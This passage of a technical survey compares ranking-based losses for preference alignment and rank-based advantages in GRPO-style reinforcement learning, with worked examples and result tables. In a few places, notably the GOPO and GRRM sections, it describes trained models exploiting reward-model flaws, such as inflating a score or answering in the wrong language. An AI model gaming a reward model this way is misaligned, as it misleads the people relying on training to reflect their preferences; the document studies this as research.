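| A over B | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B over C | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| C over D | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

B gains 0.73 and 0.27 from the pairs it should win and loses 0.12 to A, a net push of 0.88 before averaging. The average loss is 0.37. For a single pair, any loss below log 2, or 0.69, means the order is right. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) points out that this no longer holds for an average over several pairs. Here the average is below 0.69 even though B and C are in the wrong order.

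All the pairs from one group should go into the same training step, to avoid the overfitting that the InstructGPT researchers saw with shuffled pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a severe case, in which reward models learned from scientists' ratings of five hypotheses at a time. When the training data included pairs that followed logically from other pairs, accuracy reached nearly 90 percent in training but stayed below 60 percent on test data. The researchers left those pairs out, but dropping them breaks the equal-weight condition that rank-breaking needs to give correct rewards. Grouping the pairs avoids the overfitting without dropping any of them.

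In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, one training step covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. If a group of responses is too large for one step, the method in *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, moves the excess responses to a later step. Responses in different steps are not compared with each other, so some pairs are lost, but no response appears twice.

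Training time also depends largely on whether the responses to a prompt are processed together. A top-2 ranking of five responses implies seven pairs, so the model processes 14 responses if each pair is a separate example but only five if the group stays together. Tang and Feng needed 11.5 hours to train on all the pairs from such rankings, 3.5 hours with a Plackett–Luce loss on the same rankings, and 1.5 hours with one pair per prompt. Zhao and colleagues used groups of eight and found almost no difference between all pairs (12 hours 38 minutes) and Plackett–Luce (12 hours 26 minutes), while a single pair took 3 hours 28 minutes. Tang and Feng's long training time on all pairs therefore probably comes from processing the same responses repeatedly, not from the pairwise loss itself.

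### The Plackett–Luce loss

The Plackett–Luce version of DPO adds up the losses for each choice in the ranking. In the example, the steps are:

- A from all four: probability 0.64, loss 0.44
- B from B, C and D: probability 0.24, loss 1.41
- C from C and D: probability 0.88, loss 0.13

The total loss is 1.97, mostly from the second step, where the model would have chosen C. The first step pushes B down by 0.09, and the second pushes it up by 0.76. The first two steps push C down by 0.24 and 0.67, and the last pushes it up by 0.12. As with best-only labels, the strongest rival takes most of the downward push at each step, so C's share is larger here than with all pairs.

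For a top-2 ranking, the loss includes only the first two steps. The push on C becomes −0.90 and the push on D becomes −0.12, and the loss does not depend on which of them is better.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed this loss without testing it. It has since come into use. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), for example, applies it to ranked chains of video captions. The loss relies on Luce's axiom and needs a strict order. It is also a sum that grows with the size of the group, and Zhao and colleagues report numerical errors when they combined it with low-precision arithmetic.

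### LiPO: weighting pairs by their effect on the ranking

Search engines have long needed to learn rankings, and the field of learning to rank has developed many losses for that purpose. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, apply them to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as documents. Their preferred loss builds on a standard score for search results, discounted cumulative gain:

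DCG = sum over responses of G / log₂(1 + position), where G = 2^ψ − 1

ψ is a response's quality label, between 0 and 1. A good response adds most to the score when it comes first, so mistakes near the top cost more than mistakes near the bottom.

LiPO-λ uses all the pairs but gives each a weight:

loss = sum of Δ(i, j) × −log σ(r(i) − r(j)) over all pairs where i has the higher label

Δ(i, j) = |G(i) − G(j)| × |1 / log₂(1 + position of i) − 1 / log₂(1 + position of j)|

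The positions come from the model's current order, so the weights change during training. Δ is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped places.

A human ranking has no quality labels, so Liu and colleagues derive them by counting wins. Each response gets one point for every response below it and half a point for itself, and the total is divided by the number of responses in the group. For A, B, C and D this gives 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The pair that the model put in the wrong order, B and C, has a weight of 0.03, while A and D have a weight of 0.42, which is why A receives 86 percent of the upward push. If the model had swapped A and B instead, the push between the two swapped responses would be more than three times as strong.

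Liu and colleagues compared the losses on summaries and dialogue, using groups of eight responses in which a reward model had compared every pair. They also tested the losses on OpenAssistant, a public dataset with human rankings, using three responses per prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which another language model preferred the trained model's response to a reference text.

| Task and model size | All pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
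|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million parameters | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Summaries, 11 billion | 82.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Dialogue, 11 billion | 68.8 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Human rankings, 770 million | 25.5 | 23.5 | 27.1 |

LiPO-λ scores highest in every row, though usually by little more than the margin of error of about one point. Its lead is clearest in dialogue with the small model. The last row uses only 155 test prompts, so the lead over all pairs there amounts to two or three prompts. Human raters saw a larger difference in summaries, where they chose LiPO-λ's version 40 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for all pairs and 16 percent for Plackett–Luce. In dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ's response 27 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent.

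Most of the loss functions performed better when groups grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily up to eight. Its labels take a lot of computation at that size, because the number of comparisons the reward model makes grows with the square of the group size.

### Permutative Preference Alignment

LiPO-λ uses DCG only to set weights. Zhao and colleagues train directly on normalised DCG (NDCG), which is the DCG of the model's order divided by the DCG of the correct order. With the labels above, the example group has an NDCG of 0.976 out of 1.

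NDCG can't be used directly for training because a small change in a reward usually leaves the order unchanged, so the slope is zero, and the score jumps when two responses change places. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) replaces the model's order with the probability of each response being in each place. At the temperature Zhao and colleagues chose, A has a 75 percent chance of being first and C has a 24 percent chance. B's chances of being second, third and fourth are 20, 55 and 24 percent. The smoothed score is 0.940, and every reward now affects it a little.

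A further step rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 for each response. Without it, some responses would count more than once. In a test with a small model, omitting it lowered the win rate against the starting model from 64.3 to 57.3 percent.

Zhao and colleagues found that a closer approximation to NDCG gave worse results. Lowering the temperature brings the smoothed score closer to NDCG, but it also brings back NDCG's steps, with flat stretches where training makes no progress. They also suspect that a close approximation enforces distinctions between good responses of nearly equal quality. If the temperature is too high, the slope is too gentle everywhere, so the temperature needs tuning.

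Training used groups of eight responses scored by a reward model. The table gives the win rate against the starting model, averaged over four tests.

| Model | Best against worst | All pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 80.9 |

For Mistral, using all eight responses instead of two made a difference of more than ten points. The choice among losses that use all eight mattered much less. Comparing only the best response with each of the other seven did about as well as using all 28 pairs. With a third model, Llama 3.1, PPA scored higher than all pairs on AlpacaEval (61.3 to 59.6 percent) but lower on Arena-Hard (60.2 to 61.6 percent).

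Twenty people also judged 300 pairs of responses. They preferred PPA to DPO 55 percent of the time and PPA to LiPO-λ 54 percent of the time. With about 100 judgements for each comparison, the margin of error is around ten points, so both preferences could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that PPA corrects more wrongly ordered pairs than DPO. They assume that PPA produces small, consistent reward gaps and DPO produces larger, more variable ones, which is much of what they need to prove. PPA processes the same number of responses as the other losses. Its sorting step took 37 milliseconds per group, compared with 0.7 for DPO's pairwise calculation, but the difference was too small to lengthen training noticeably.

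### Mallows-RMJ: order without distance

Under Bradley–Terry, a larger difference in reward makes the judge's choice more predictable. Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) framework can use other assumptions about judges. In its Mallows-RMJ version, the better of two responses wins with a fixed probability of 1 / (1 + φ), however much better it is. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how inconsistent the judge is on a given prompt.

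For a full ranking y1, …, yK, the training loss is

loss = −log φ × sum over i = 1, …, K − 1 of (K − i) × σ(r(yi+1) − r(yi))

The sum includes only pairs of neighbours in the ranking. In the example, the pair A and B has weight 3, B and C has weight 2, and C and D has weight 1. A top-2 ranking keeps the term for A and B, then compares B with each unranked response.

The original model counts only whether each pair is in the right order. This count has no usable gradient, so Tang and Feng replace it with the logistic function σ. The size of the gap between the model's own rewards then affects training again, although the judge's labels still don't indicate how far apart the responses are.

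This loss has its largest gradient when two rewards are close. If the implicit rewards put a pair in the opposite order from the judge, with a gap of 5, the gradient from that pair is 0.007 before weighting, compared with 0.99 for DPO. Like KTO, the loss is therefore less affected by wrong labels but slow to correct the model's confident mistakes.

φ has to come from somewhere, and Tang and Feng estimate it from how predictable the words in the responses are to a language model. If the average uncertainty about the next token is 10 percent of its maximum, the group gets a weight of 2.3, and at 1 percent it gets 4.6. The loss thus concentrates on prompts with highly predictable responses. Predictable wording is not the same as agreement among judges, though. When a model has only one way to answer a question, its responses may be nearly identical, and their ranking may then mean very little.

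### f-RPO: winners against losers

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) starts from two distributions of responses, one of winners and one of losers. A response in the middle of a ranking belongs partly to both, since it beats some responses and loses to others. The paper's method, f-RPO, trains the model to tell the two distributions apart. The "f" refers to a family of measures of how much two distributions differ.

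With the weights that Haldar and colleagues use, a group of four divides like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight as winner | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Weight as loser | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −0.64 |

The two versions that worked best in their experiments have these losses:

total variation: −½ × sum of difference × σ(r)

reverse KL: sum of (winner weight × exp(−r) + loser weight × r)

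Neither formula contains the difference between two rewards, so the push on B depends on B's rank and reward, and would be the same if C's reward were 10. The pushes within a group need not cancel, so the whole group's rewards can drift up or down. The same is true of KTO, which Haldar and colleagues show to be a special case of their approach for pairs.

With unlimited data, the learned rewards provably never reverse the true order, though they can tie. The proof assumes that the responses to a prompt are independent samples from one distribution, that no two are equally good, and that the model can represent the ideal solution. Under total variation, the ideal reward is infinitely high for responses more likely to be winners than losers and infinitely low for those more likely to be losers, so in the limit this version only separates good responses from bad ones.

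Under reverse KL, the ideal rewards are finite if every kind of response sometimes wins and sometimes loses. But in a fixed training set, the last response in a group has no weight as a winner. The loss pushes its reward down with a force of 0.64 no matter how low it already is, so training for a long time on the same groups could be risky.

### Whether a ranking should include distances

Liu and colleagues object that most of these losses ignore how much better one response is than another. They compare two groups with quality labels of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first has a clear winner and a clear loser, and the second is nearly a three-way tie, yet both produce the same ranking, so the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses treat them identically. LiPO-λ gives pairs in the first group about 40 to 60 times as much weight as the corresponding pairs in the second, if the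 model ranks the responses in both groups in the same order.

This is an advantage only if the labels are accurate. An overconfident reward model could score two nearly equal responses 0.99 and 0.01, and LiPO-λ would then put too much weight on the difference between them. Tang and Feng argue that using only the order of the responses makes training more robust to such errors.

The experiments don't settle whether distances help or only the order matters. Liu and colleagues found that LiPO-λ did worse when they replaced the differences in gain with a constant, which suggests that distances help. But they used the same reward model to supply the labels and to choose the best version of each trained model. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing 2^ψ − 1 with plain ψ made little difference to PPA, and concluded that the correct order is what matters. This was a weak test, because the two functions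 never differ by more than 0.09 between 0 and 1.

A large set of human rankings still shows how far apart two responses are in quality, because people reverse the order of close responses more often. A reward model that always gives the same scores never reverses the order, so converting its scores to ranks discards the distances entirely.

One way to keep them is to train each pair on a probability instead of a winner. If a response wins with probability p, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 4.6 for p = 0.99 and 0.04 for p = 0.51. These probabilities are worth checking against a sample of human choices before they are used. Among pairs where the reward model gives one response a 70 percent chance of winning, people should prefer that response about 70 percent of the time.

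### Ties

A pairwise loss can handle ties easily. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, used a 50/50 label for tied answers. If the judge had called B and C equal, this label would push B up and C down by 0.23, and the push would disappear once their rewards matched. If the pair were left out, the gap could remain.

A Plackett–Luce loss needs a strict order, so someone has to break the tie between B and C. Under the pairwise loss, ranking B first pushes the pair 0.73 towards B, and ranking C first pushes it 0.27 towards C. The average is again 0.23 towards B, so choosing the order at random in every update works, on average, like a 50/50 label. Choosing the order once and keeping it trains the model on a preference between B and C that nobody expressed.

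Jagerman, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2017), in *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank*, studied this problem in web search. In their example, eight documents have three grades, with two in the top grade and three in each of the others. The documents have 72 equally correct orders, but ListMLE, the search version of the Plackett–Luce loss, picks one and treats it as the only correct one. Their alternative, ListPL, draws a new order for every update, with higher-graded documents more likely to come first.

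On a dataset of 10,000 search queries, ListPL ranked unseen results significantly better than ListMLE. ListMLE's performance on new queries began to decline after about 100 passes through the data, which suggests that it was memorising arbitrary orders. Language models usually make only one or a few passes over preference data, so this may harm them less.

When Haldar and colleagues scored groups of five responses with a reward model, 11.5 percent of the groups contained an exact tie, partly because the model calculated its scores at low precision. They dropped these groups and any others in which two responses scored less than 0.5 apart. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) asked language models directly whether two responses were equally good, which finds ties that a forced choice would hide.

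A 50/50 label suits only real ties. If nobody compared two responses, it is better to leave out the pair or add up the probabilities of both orders.

### Unreliable lower ranks and near-certain preferences

Judges are often less careful with the bottom of a ranking. Suppose the judge in the example had accidentally swapped C and D, giving the order A, B, D, C. The table shows how much of the total upward push would then go to D, the worst response.

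| Loss | Share of upward push going to D |
|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, full ranking | 43% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 36% |
| All pairs | 30% |
| LiPO-λ | 11% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 0% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0% |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 only | 0% |

The full Plackett–Luce loss is the most sensitive to errors in the lower ranks because the last choice, between the two remaining responses, counts as much as the first. If judges can't reliably order the lower ranks, the simplest remedy is to train on only the top two or three. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) instead modifies the Plackett–Luce loss to allow for errors in the ranking.

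The opposite difficulty arises when a ranking is almost certain. If A always beats B, no finite reward gap minimises the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce loss. The gradient with respect to the gap shrinks to 0.007 at a gap of 5 but never reaches zero, so the model can keep moving away from the reference model. Reward models usually produce such rankings because they give the same order every time. If the probability that A beats B is instead set below 1, the loss is minimised at a finite gap. PPA's score can't exceed 1, so its gradient also shrinks once the order is clearly right. Mallows-RMJ's gradient does too, but its estimate of φ gives extra weight to prompts where the model is already nearly certain what to write.

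### Choosing a loss

Training on all pairs from a ranking in the same training step is a reasonable starting point. This method can handle ties and missing comparisons, and it was usually within three points of the best-performing loss in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. Tang and Feng got poor results with it, but judging by their training times, they seem to have treated the pairs as separate examples.

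| Loss | Best suited to | Cost for a group of K | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Little computing power, or an unreliable middle order | 2 responses | Ignores the middle and exaggerates reward gaps |
| All pairs | Rankings with ties or missing comparisons | K responses, if they stay together | Overfitting if the pairs are scattered |
| Plackett–Luce, full ranking | Strict rankings that are reliable down to the last place | K responses | Learns arbitrary orders and errors at the bottom |
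| Plackett–Luce, top k | Rankings that are reliable only near the top | K responses | Learns nothing about the order of the rest |
| LiPO-λ | Well-calibrated scores, when the top matters most | K responses, plus scores for every pair if a reward model supplies them | Follows errors in the scores and is slow to correct the middle |
| PPA | Getting the order right without widening the gaps | K responses and a sorting step | Stalls if the temperature is too low |
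| Mallows-RMJ | A trustworthy order with untrustworthy scores | K responses and an estimate of φ | Slow to correct confident mistakes |
| f-RPO | Strict rankings with clear differences in quality | K responses | Does not compare neighbours directly, and rewards can drift |

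## Using ranks within groups in reinforcement learning

The losses described so far train on groups of responses that someone labelled beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new groups at every step, far faster than people could label them, so the labels come from a reward model, a judge model or an automatic check. These labels reflect human preferences only to the extent that their source does.

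### Group relative policy optimisation

The DeepSeekMath project introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 to train models in mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, one step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of G responses.
2. A reward model or checker gives each response i a score, r(i).
3. Each response gets an advantage, A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / spread, where the mean and the spread (the standard deviation) are those of the group's scores.
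4. Training makes the tokens of each response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage.

Training a model to imitate its own responses doesn't change it on average. GRPO weights each response by its advantage, which shifts the model toward responses with higher advantages. It keeps the changes small by clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, such as 20 percent, and by penalizing drift from the reference model.

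If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when the score is only pass or fail. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of prompts whose responses included both passes and failures fell below 40 percent late in training.

When results are mixed, pass/fail scores amount to a good/bad split. If a share p of the group passes, the advantages, as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives them, are

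pass: √((1 − p) / p)

fail: −√(p / (1 − p))

If two responses in a group of five pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1.22 and each failure gets −0.82. If one response in a group of eight passes, it gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. All passes in a group get the same advantage, as do all failures, whereas MPO favours the good responses that the model already rates highly.

These sizes may not matter much. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) kept only the sign of each result, used one scale for all groups, and rebalanced the positive and negative sides. This matched GRPO on maths problems with open answers and did better on problems with only a few possible answers, where GRPO gives a very large advantage to a lucky guess among many wrong answers.

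### From scores to evenly spaced ranks

In February 2026, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, proposed replacing GRPO's advantages with ranks. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), gives the best response an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them:

A(i) = 2 − (rank(i) − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

The rest of GRPO stays the same. (*Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a different method with the same acronym.)

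Suppose a reward model gives five responses the scores 0.90, 0.50, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.49 and their standard deviation is 0.253. The last column shows what GRPO would do if the first score were 5 instead of 0.90.

| Response | Score | GRPO | GOPO | GRPO if A scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.62 | 2 | 1.99 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.44 |
| C | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.45 |
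| D | 0.47 | −0.08 | −1 | −0.45 |
| E | 0.10 | −1.54 | −2 | −0.65 |

Choi and colleagues argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, they rank responses more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. The last column supports this. If A gets an inflated score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, GRPO pushes B down about two thirds as hard as E, and the difference between an average response and a bad one nearly disappears, while GOPO's advantages don't change. Ranks limit the damage to the other responses, but A still gets the largest reward.

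The opposite problem occurs in the middle of the group, where GOPO exaggerates small gaps. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, a gap of 0.02 means that B would beat C in 50.5 percent of comparisons, while A would beat B in 60 percent. GOPO treats both gaps as one step in rank. B, C and D account for 20 percent of the sum of squared advantages under GOPO and 0.2 percent under GRPO, although a slightly different reward model could easily reverse their order. Over many groups, such ordering errors tend to cancel out, but they make each update noisier. LiPO is motivated by the same objection, that rankings omit how much better one response is than another.

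GRPO also inflates trivial gaps between scores, because it divides by the spread. If all the gaps in the example were a hundred times smaller, the GRPO column would be the same. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and says it leads image generators to learn to exploit tiny gaps. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that in a group of two, only the order of the scores matters. The better response gets 1 and the worse gets −1, whether the scores are 0.90 and 0.10 or 0.50 and 0.49.

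*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation, where a list's score is the share of 40 respondents who named an item on it. If one list in a group contains an item that a single respondent named and the other lists score zero, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item.

GRPO keeps the proportions between the gaps in a group's scores but discards their overall size, while GOPO discards both. Neither method can distinguish a group with a clear winner from a group of near-copies with the same pattern of scores. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so nearly equal scores produce only small advantages.

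### Ranks and scores from the same reward model

Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model with GRPO and with GOPO, using groups of eight responses. The tasks included summarising posts and answering chat messages. Both methods used the same open reward models, mostly Skywork. GPT-5 compared responses from the GRPO-trained and GOPO-trained models at many points in training and at three sampling temperatures. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that GOPO won.

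| Model size | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, final | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55 | 56 | 51 | 52 |
| 4 billion | 53 | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| 8 billion | 57 | 56 | 53 | 57 |

GOPO is ahead in every cell, usually by a few points. It also reached GRPO's best reward-model score in about half as many steps. GOPO was ahead on a third task too, following instructions with constraints such as a length limit, where an automatic check replaced GPT-5.

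GOPO and GRPO differ in the size of their advantages as well as the spacing. In groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so GOPO's advantages are typically 1.31 times as large. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio and connect it with GOPO's faster drift from the reference model. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant increase in the gradient, but larger advantages still reduce the weight of the drift penalty relative to the reward. Some of GOPO's lead could therefore come from a weaker penalty. Dividing its rank-based advantages by 1.31 would test this.

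Niu and colleagues' comparison is cleaner in this respect. They converted ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1 and put these through the same GRPO formula as ordinary scores, which in its standard form scales both to the same overall size. They trained a small Qwen3 model on writing tasks, and another model graded the results out of 100. Using ranks instead of scores raised the grade from 72.9 to 73.6 with the Skywork reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another called URM. The grade before reinforcement learning was 70.9, so ranks increased the gain from training by about a third with Skywork and about three quarters with URM.

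In both studies, any human influence comes through the reward models. Skywork was trained on preference data that people and AI systems had curated together. Replacing its scores with ranks changes how training uses its judgements, but any mistakes in how it orders the responses remain.

### Comparing responses before ranking them

A ranking made by sorting separate scores inherits the errors in those scores. Niu and colleagues also trained a model that reads four responses at once and ranks them. The writing grade rose to 81.3 with this model, a far larger gain than from converting scores to ranks. However, they trained the ranking model on new data for the purpose, while the other reward models were ready-made, so the gain can't all be attributed to reading the responses together.

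Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, studied joint reading more closely, in translation. Their Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) reads a sentence and up to four translations of it, writes a comparison, and then gives a ranking and matching scores. They trained it on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled. Further training rewarded it for the share of translation pairs it ordered as Gemini did.

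The ranks therefore come from a model, but Yang and colleagues tested them against people. Five of their test sets had human quality ratings. The sixth contained difficult material such as idioms and slang, and the judge was counted as correct when it preferred an expert's translation to a model's. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, averaged over all six sets.

| Judge | Translations read separately | Translations read together |
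|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7 | 67.7 |
| Trained judge with 7 billion parameters | 48.6 | 64.4 |

Much of this improvement may come from fewer ties. The test counts a tie as an error if the correct scores differ, and judges that read translations separately often gave several of them the maximum score. Gemini gave the maximum score to between 28 and 64 percent of translations when it read them separately, depending on the test set, and to between 22 and 40 percent when it read them together.

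An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model seldom gives ties, because its scores are not whole numbers. Yang and colleagues trained one on the same Gemini labels. Although it scored each translation separately, it got 62.8 percent of pairs right on the five sets with human ratings, compared with 62.5 percent for GRRM. GRRM did better on the difficult set, where it got 73.9 percent right, compared with 58.8 percent for the Bradley–Terry model.

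They then used the reward models to train a translation model with GRPO, in groups of four. A language model graded the translations out of 100. BLEURT, in the third row, is an automatic measure that compares a translation with one written by a person.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
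| Bradley–Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Trained judge, separate scores | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The very low grades arose because the translator, when trained with the Bradley–Terry model or the separate judge, learned to answer in English even when the prompt asked for another language. Those two reward models failed to penalise this, but GRRM did. GRRM's lead over them is therefore mainly evidence that it was harder to exploit. Its lead over BLEURT is about two points. GRRM also supplies scores, which keep some information about distance, so this experiment tests the effect of reading responses together, not the effect of removing distances.

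Yang and colleagues warn that a relative judge can give a high score to the best of several bad translations, and they suggest adding an absolute measure of quality. Under GRPO, an absolute score would not help by itself, because subtracting the group's mean removes information about how good the group is overall. Training would also need something that this subtraction doesn't cancel, such as a rule that no response scoring below a fixed threshold gets a positive advantage.

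### Ranks from pairwise wins

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*RRC*, 2026) built ranks by having a judge compare two responses at a time. They trained the judge on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 examples with human preferences and written feedback, so the ranks do derive from human judgments. Each response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats. If the judge's choices form a cycle, the method finds an order that contradicts as few of the judge's votes as possible.

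Wang and colleagues say that reward gaps should reflect how much better one response is than another, and that counting wins achieves this. But in a group of five responses with no preference cycles, the counts are always 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are the same even steps as in GOPO, and a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Using the share of repeated votes that each response wins, instead of the majority verdict, would preserve some information about how much better one response is.

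The main baseline used the same judge but compared each response with only one reference response. The reward was the judge's probability of preferring the trained model's response to the reference. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model's win rate was 35.8 percent with this baseline and 38.7 percent with win counts. Taking a majority of eight votes on each pair raised it to 40.0 percent. Win counts need more comparisons per response, so the gain may come partly from the extra judging.

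### RankBuffer

Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons, and the next group for the same prompt needs another 28. *RankBuffer* (September 2026) describes a method for reusing earlier judgements. For each prompt, the method keeps a short list of old responses, called anchors, in order from worst to best.

Four anchors create five intervals, including one below the worst anchor and one above the best. The judge reads the anchors and places each new response in an interval, which it can do for all the responses in parallel. If several land in the same interval, the judge ranks them against each other. Suppose that among the five egg responses, A lands above the best anchor, B and C share a lower interval, and D and E land in separate intervals below that. The full order then takes five placements and one ranking of B and C, for a total of six judgements instead of the ten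 needed to compare every pair. RankBuffer converts the order into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1 and passes them to GRPO.

The anchors change as the model improves. RankBuffer adds an anchor when a response falls outside the current range or when three or more responses fall within the same inner interval. It removes an inner anchor after three passes through the data with no new responses nearby. The average number of anchors per list grew from four to about seven and a half over four passes.

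The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 open-ended prompts. The same judge model, a larger Qwen3, supplied every reward. The table gives the average score on four chat and writing benchmarks and the amount of judging during training.

| Method | Average score | Judge calls | Judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with separate scores | 53.1 | 31,400 | 25 million |
| Dr. GRPO (no division by the spread) | 45.6 | 31,600 | 22 million |
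| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 36,900 | 89 million |
| Knockout tournament (ArenaRL) | 57.5 | 101,400 | 155 million |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 56.4 | 103,000 | 188 million |
| All pairs, counting wins (RRC) | 57.7 | 104,000 | 201 million |

RankBuffer did about as well as the methods that compare far more pairs. The methods in the last two rows use almost the same information and still differ by 1.3 points, so smaller differences among the ranking methods probably mean little. RankBuffer clearly reduces the amount of judging, but it uses 3.5 times as many tokens as scoring each response separately because the judge has to reread the anchors for every placement.

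One experiment comes close to isolating the value of a finer ranking. The researchers kept the judge, starting anchors and training method the same, but gave all responses in the same interval their average rank instead of ranking them against each other. The score fell from 57.3 to 54.3. In another test, they gave the judge only the anchors' ordered labels, without the text. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 82.8 to 51.9 percent, so the judge needs actual examples of quality.

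Updating the anchors had less consistent effects. It raised the average by 2.3 points when the first anchors came from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses, but lowered the average by 1.2 points when those anchors came from the model being trained.

None of these results shows that people prefer the trained model. One language model wrote the judging criteria, and another, the judge, both ranked the responses and graded all four benchmarks. The trained model may have learned to produce what that particular judge scores highly. The judge also scored responses differently for GRPO, rating each one separately from 0 to 10. Converting those ratings to ranks would have shown how much of the gain came from comparing responses and how much from spacing the scores evenly.

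### Correctness first, preference second

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, but a correct answer can still come with poor reasoning. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, November 2026) combines answer checks with scores from a process reward model, which rates the steps of the reasoning. It ranks all correct responses above all incorrect ones and orders each set by process score. It then assigns advantages from 2 to −2 as in GOPO, with tied responses sharing their average rank. In a group of six with three correct answers, an incorrect response with the highest process score in the group gets −0.4. GOPO would give it 2 if it used the process scores alone.

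Niu and colleagues had already ranked correct responses first in January, with shorter ones above much longer ones. They also kept any negative advantage for a correct response negligible. G3PO doesn't do this, so if seven of eight responses are correct, the three lowest-ranked correct ones get advantages of −0.29, −0.86 and −1.43, and training makes them less likely.

G3PO's most useful experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems using different rewards and advantages, and measured average accuracy across seven tests.

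| Reward | Advantage from scores (GRPO) | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4 | 36.0 |
| Process score only | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Both, equally weighted | 37.5 | – |
| Both, 80 percent correctness | 39.5 | – |
| Both, correctness first (G3PO) | – | 42.1 |

Ranks helped slightly when process scores were the only reward and hurt slightly when pass/fail results were. The second finding is unsurprising, since pass/fail results don't order the correct responses.

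Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's lead to giving correctness strict priority. However, if process scores lie between 0 and 1, the run that gave correctness a weight of 80 percent scored every correct response at least 0.8 and every incorrect one at most 0.2. That run would then have given correctness the same strict priority and ordered the responses in each group as G3PO does. The remaining difference of 2.6 points would have to come from something else, such as the spacing between rewards.

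Suppose two correct responses have process scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two incorrect ones have 0.8 and 0.2. With the 80 percent weight, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.09, 0.90, −0.85 and −1.13. G3PO gives them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. The order is the same, but the better correct response gets three times the advantage of the other under G3PO and only 1.2 times under GRPO. Even spacing makes the process score much more influential among correct responses. However, 2.6 points is an uncertain estimate of what the spacing contributes, because G3PO's advantages are also larger overall, as in GOPO, and each maths result comes from a single training run.

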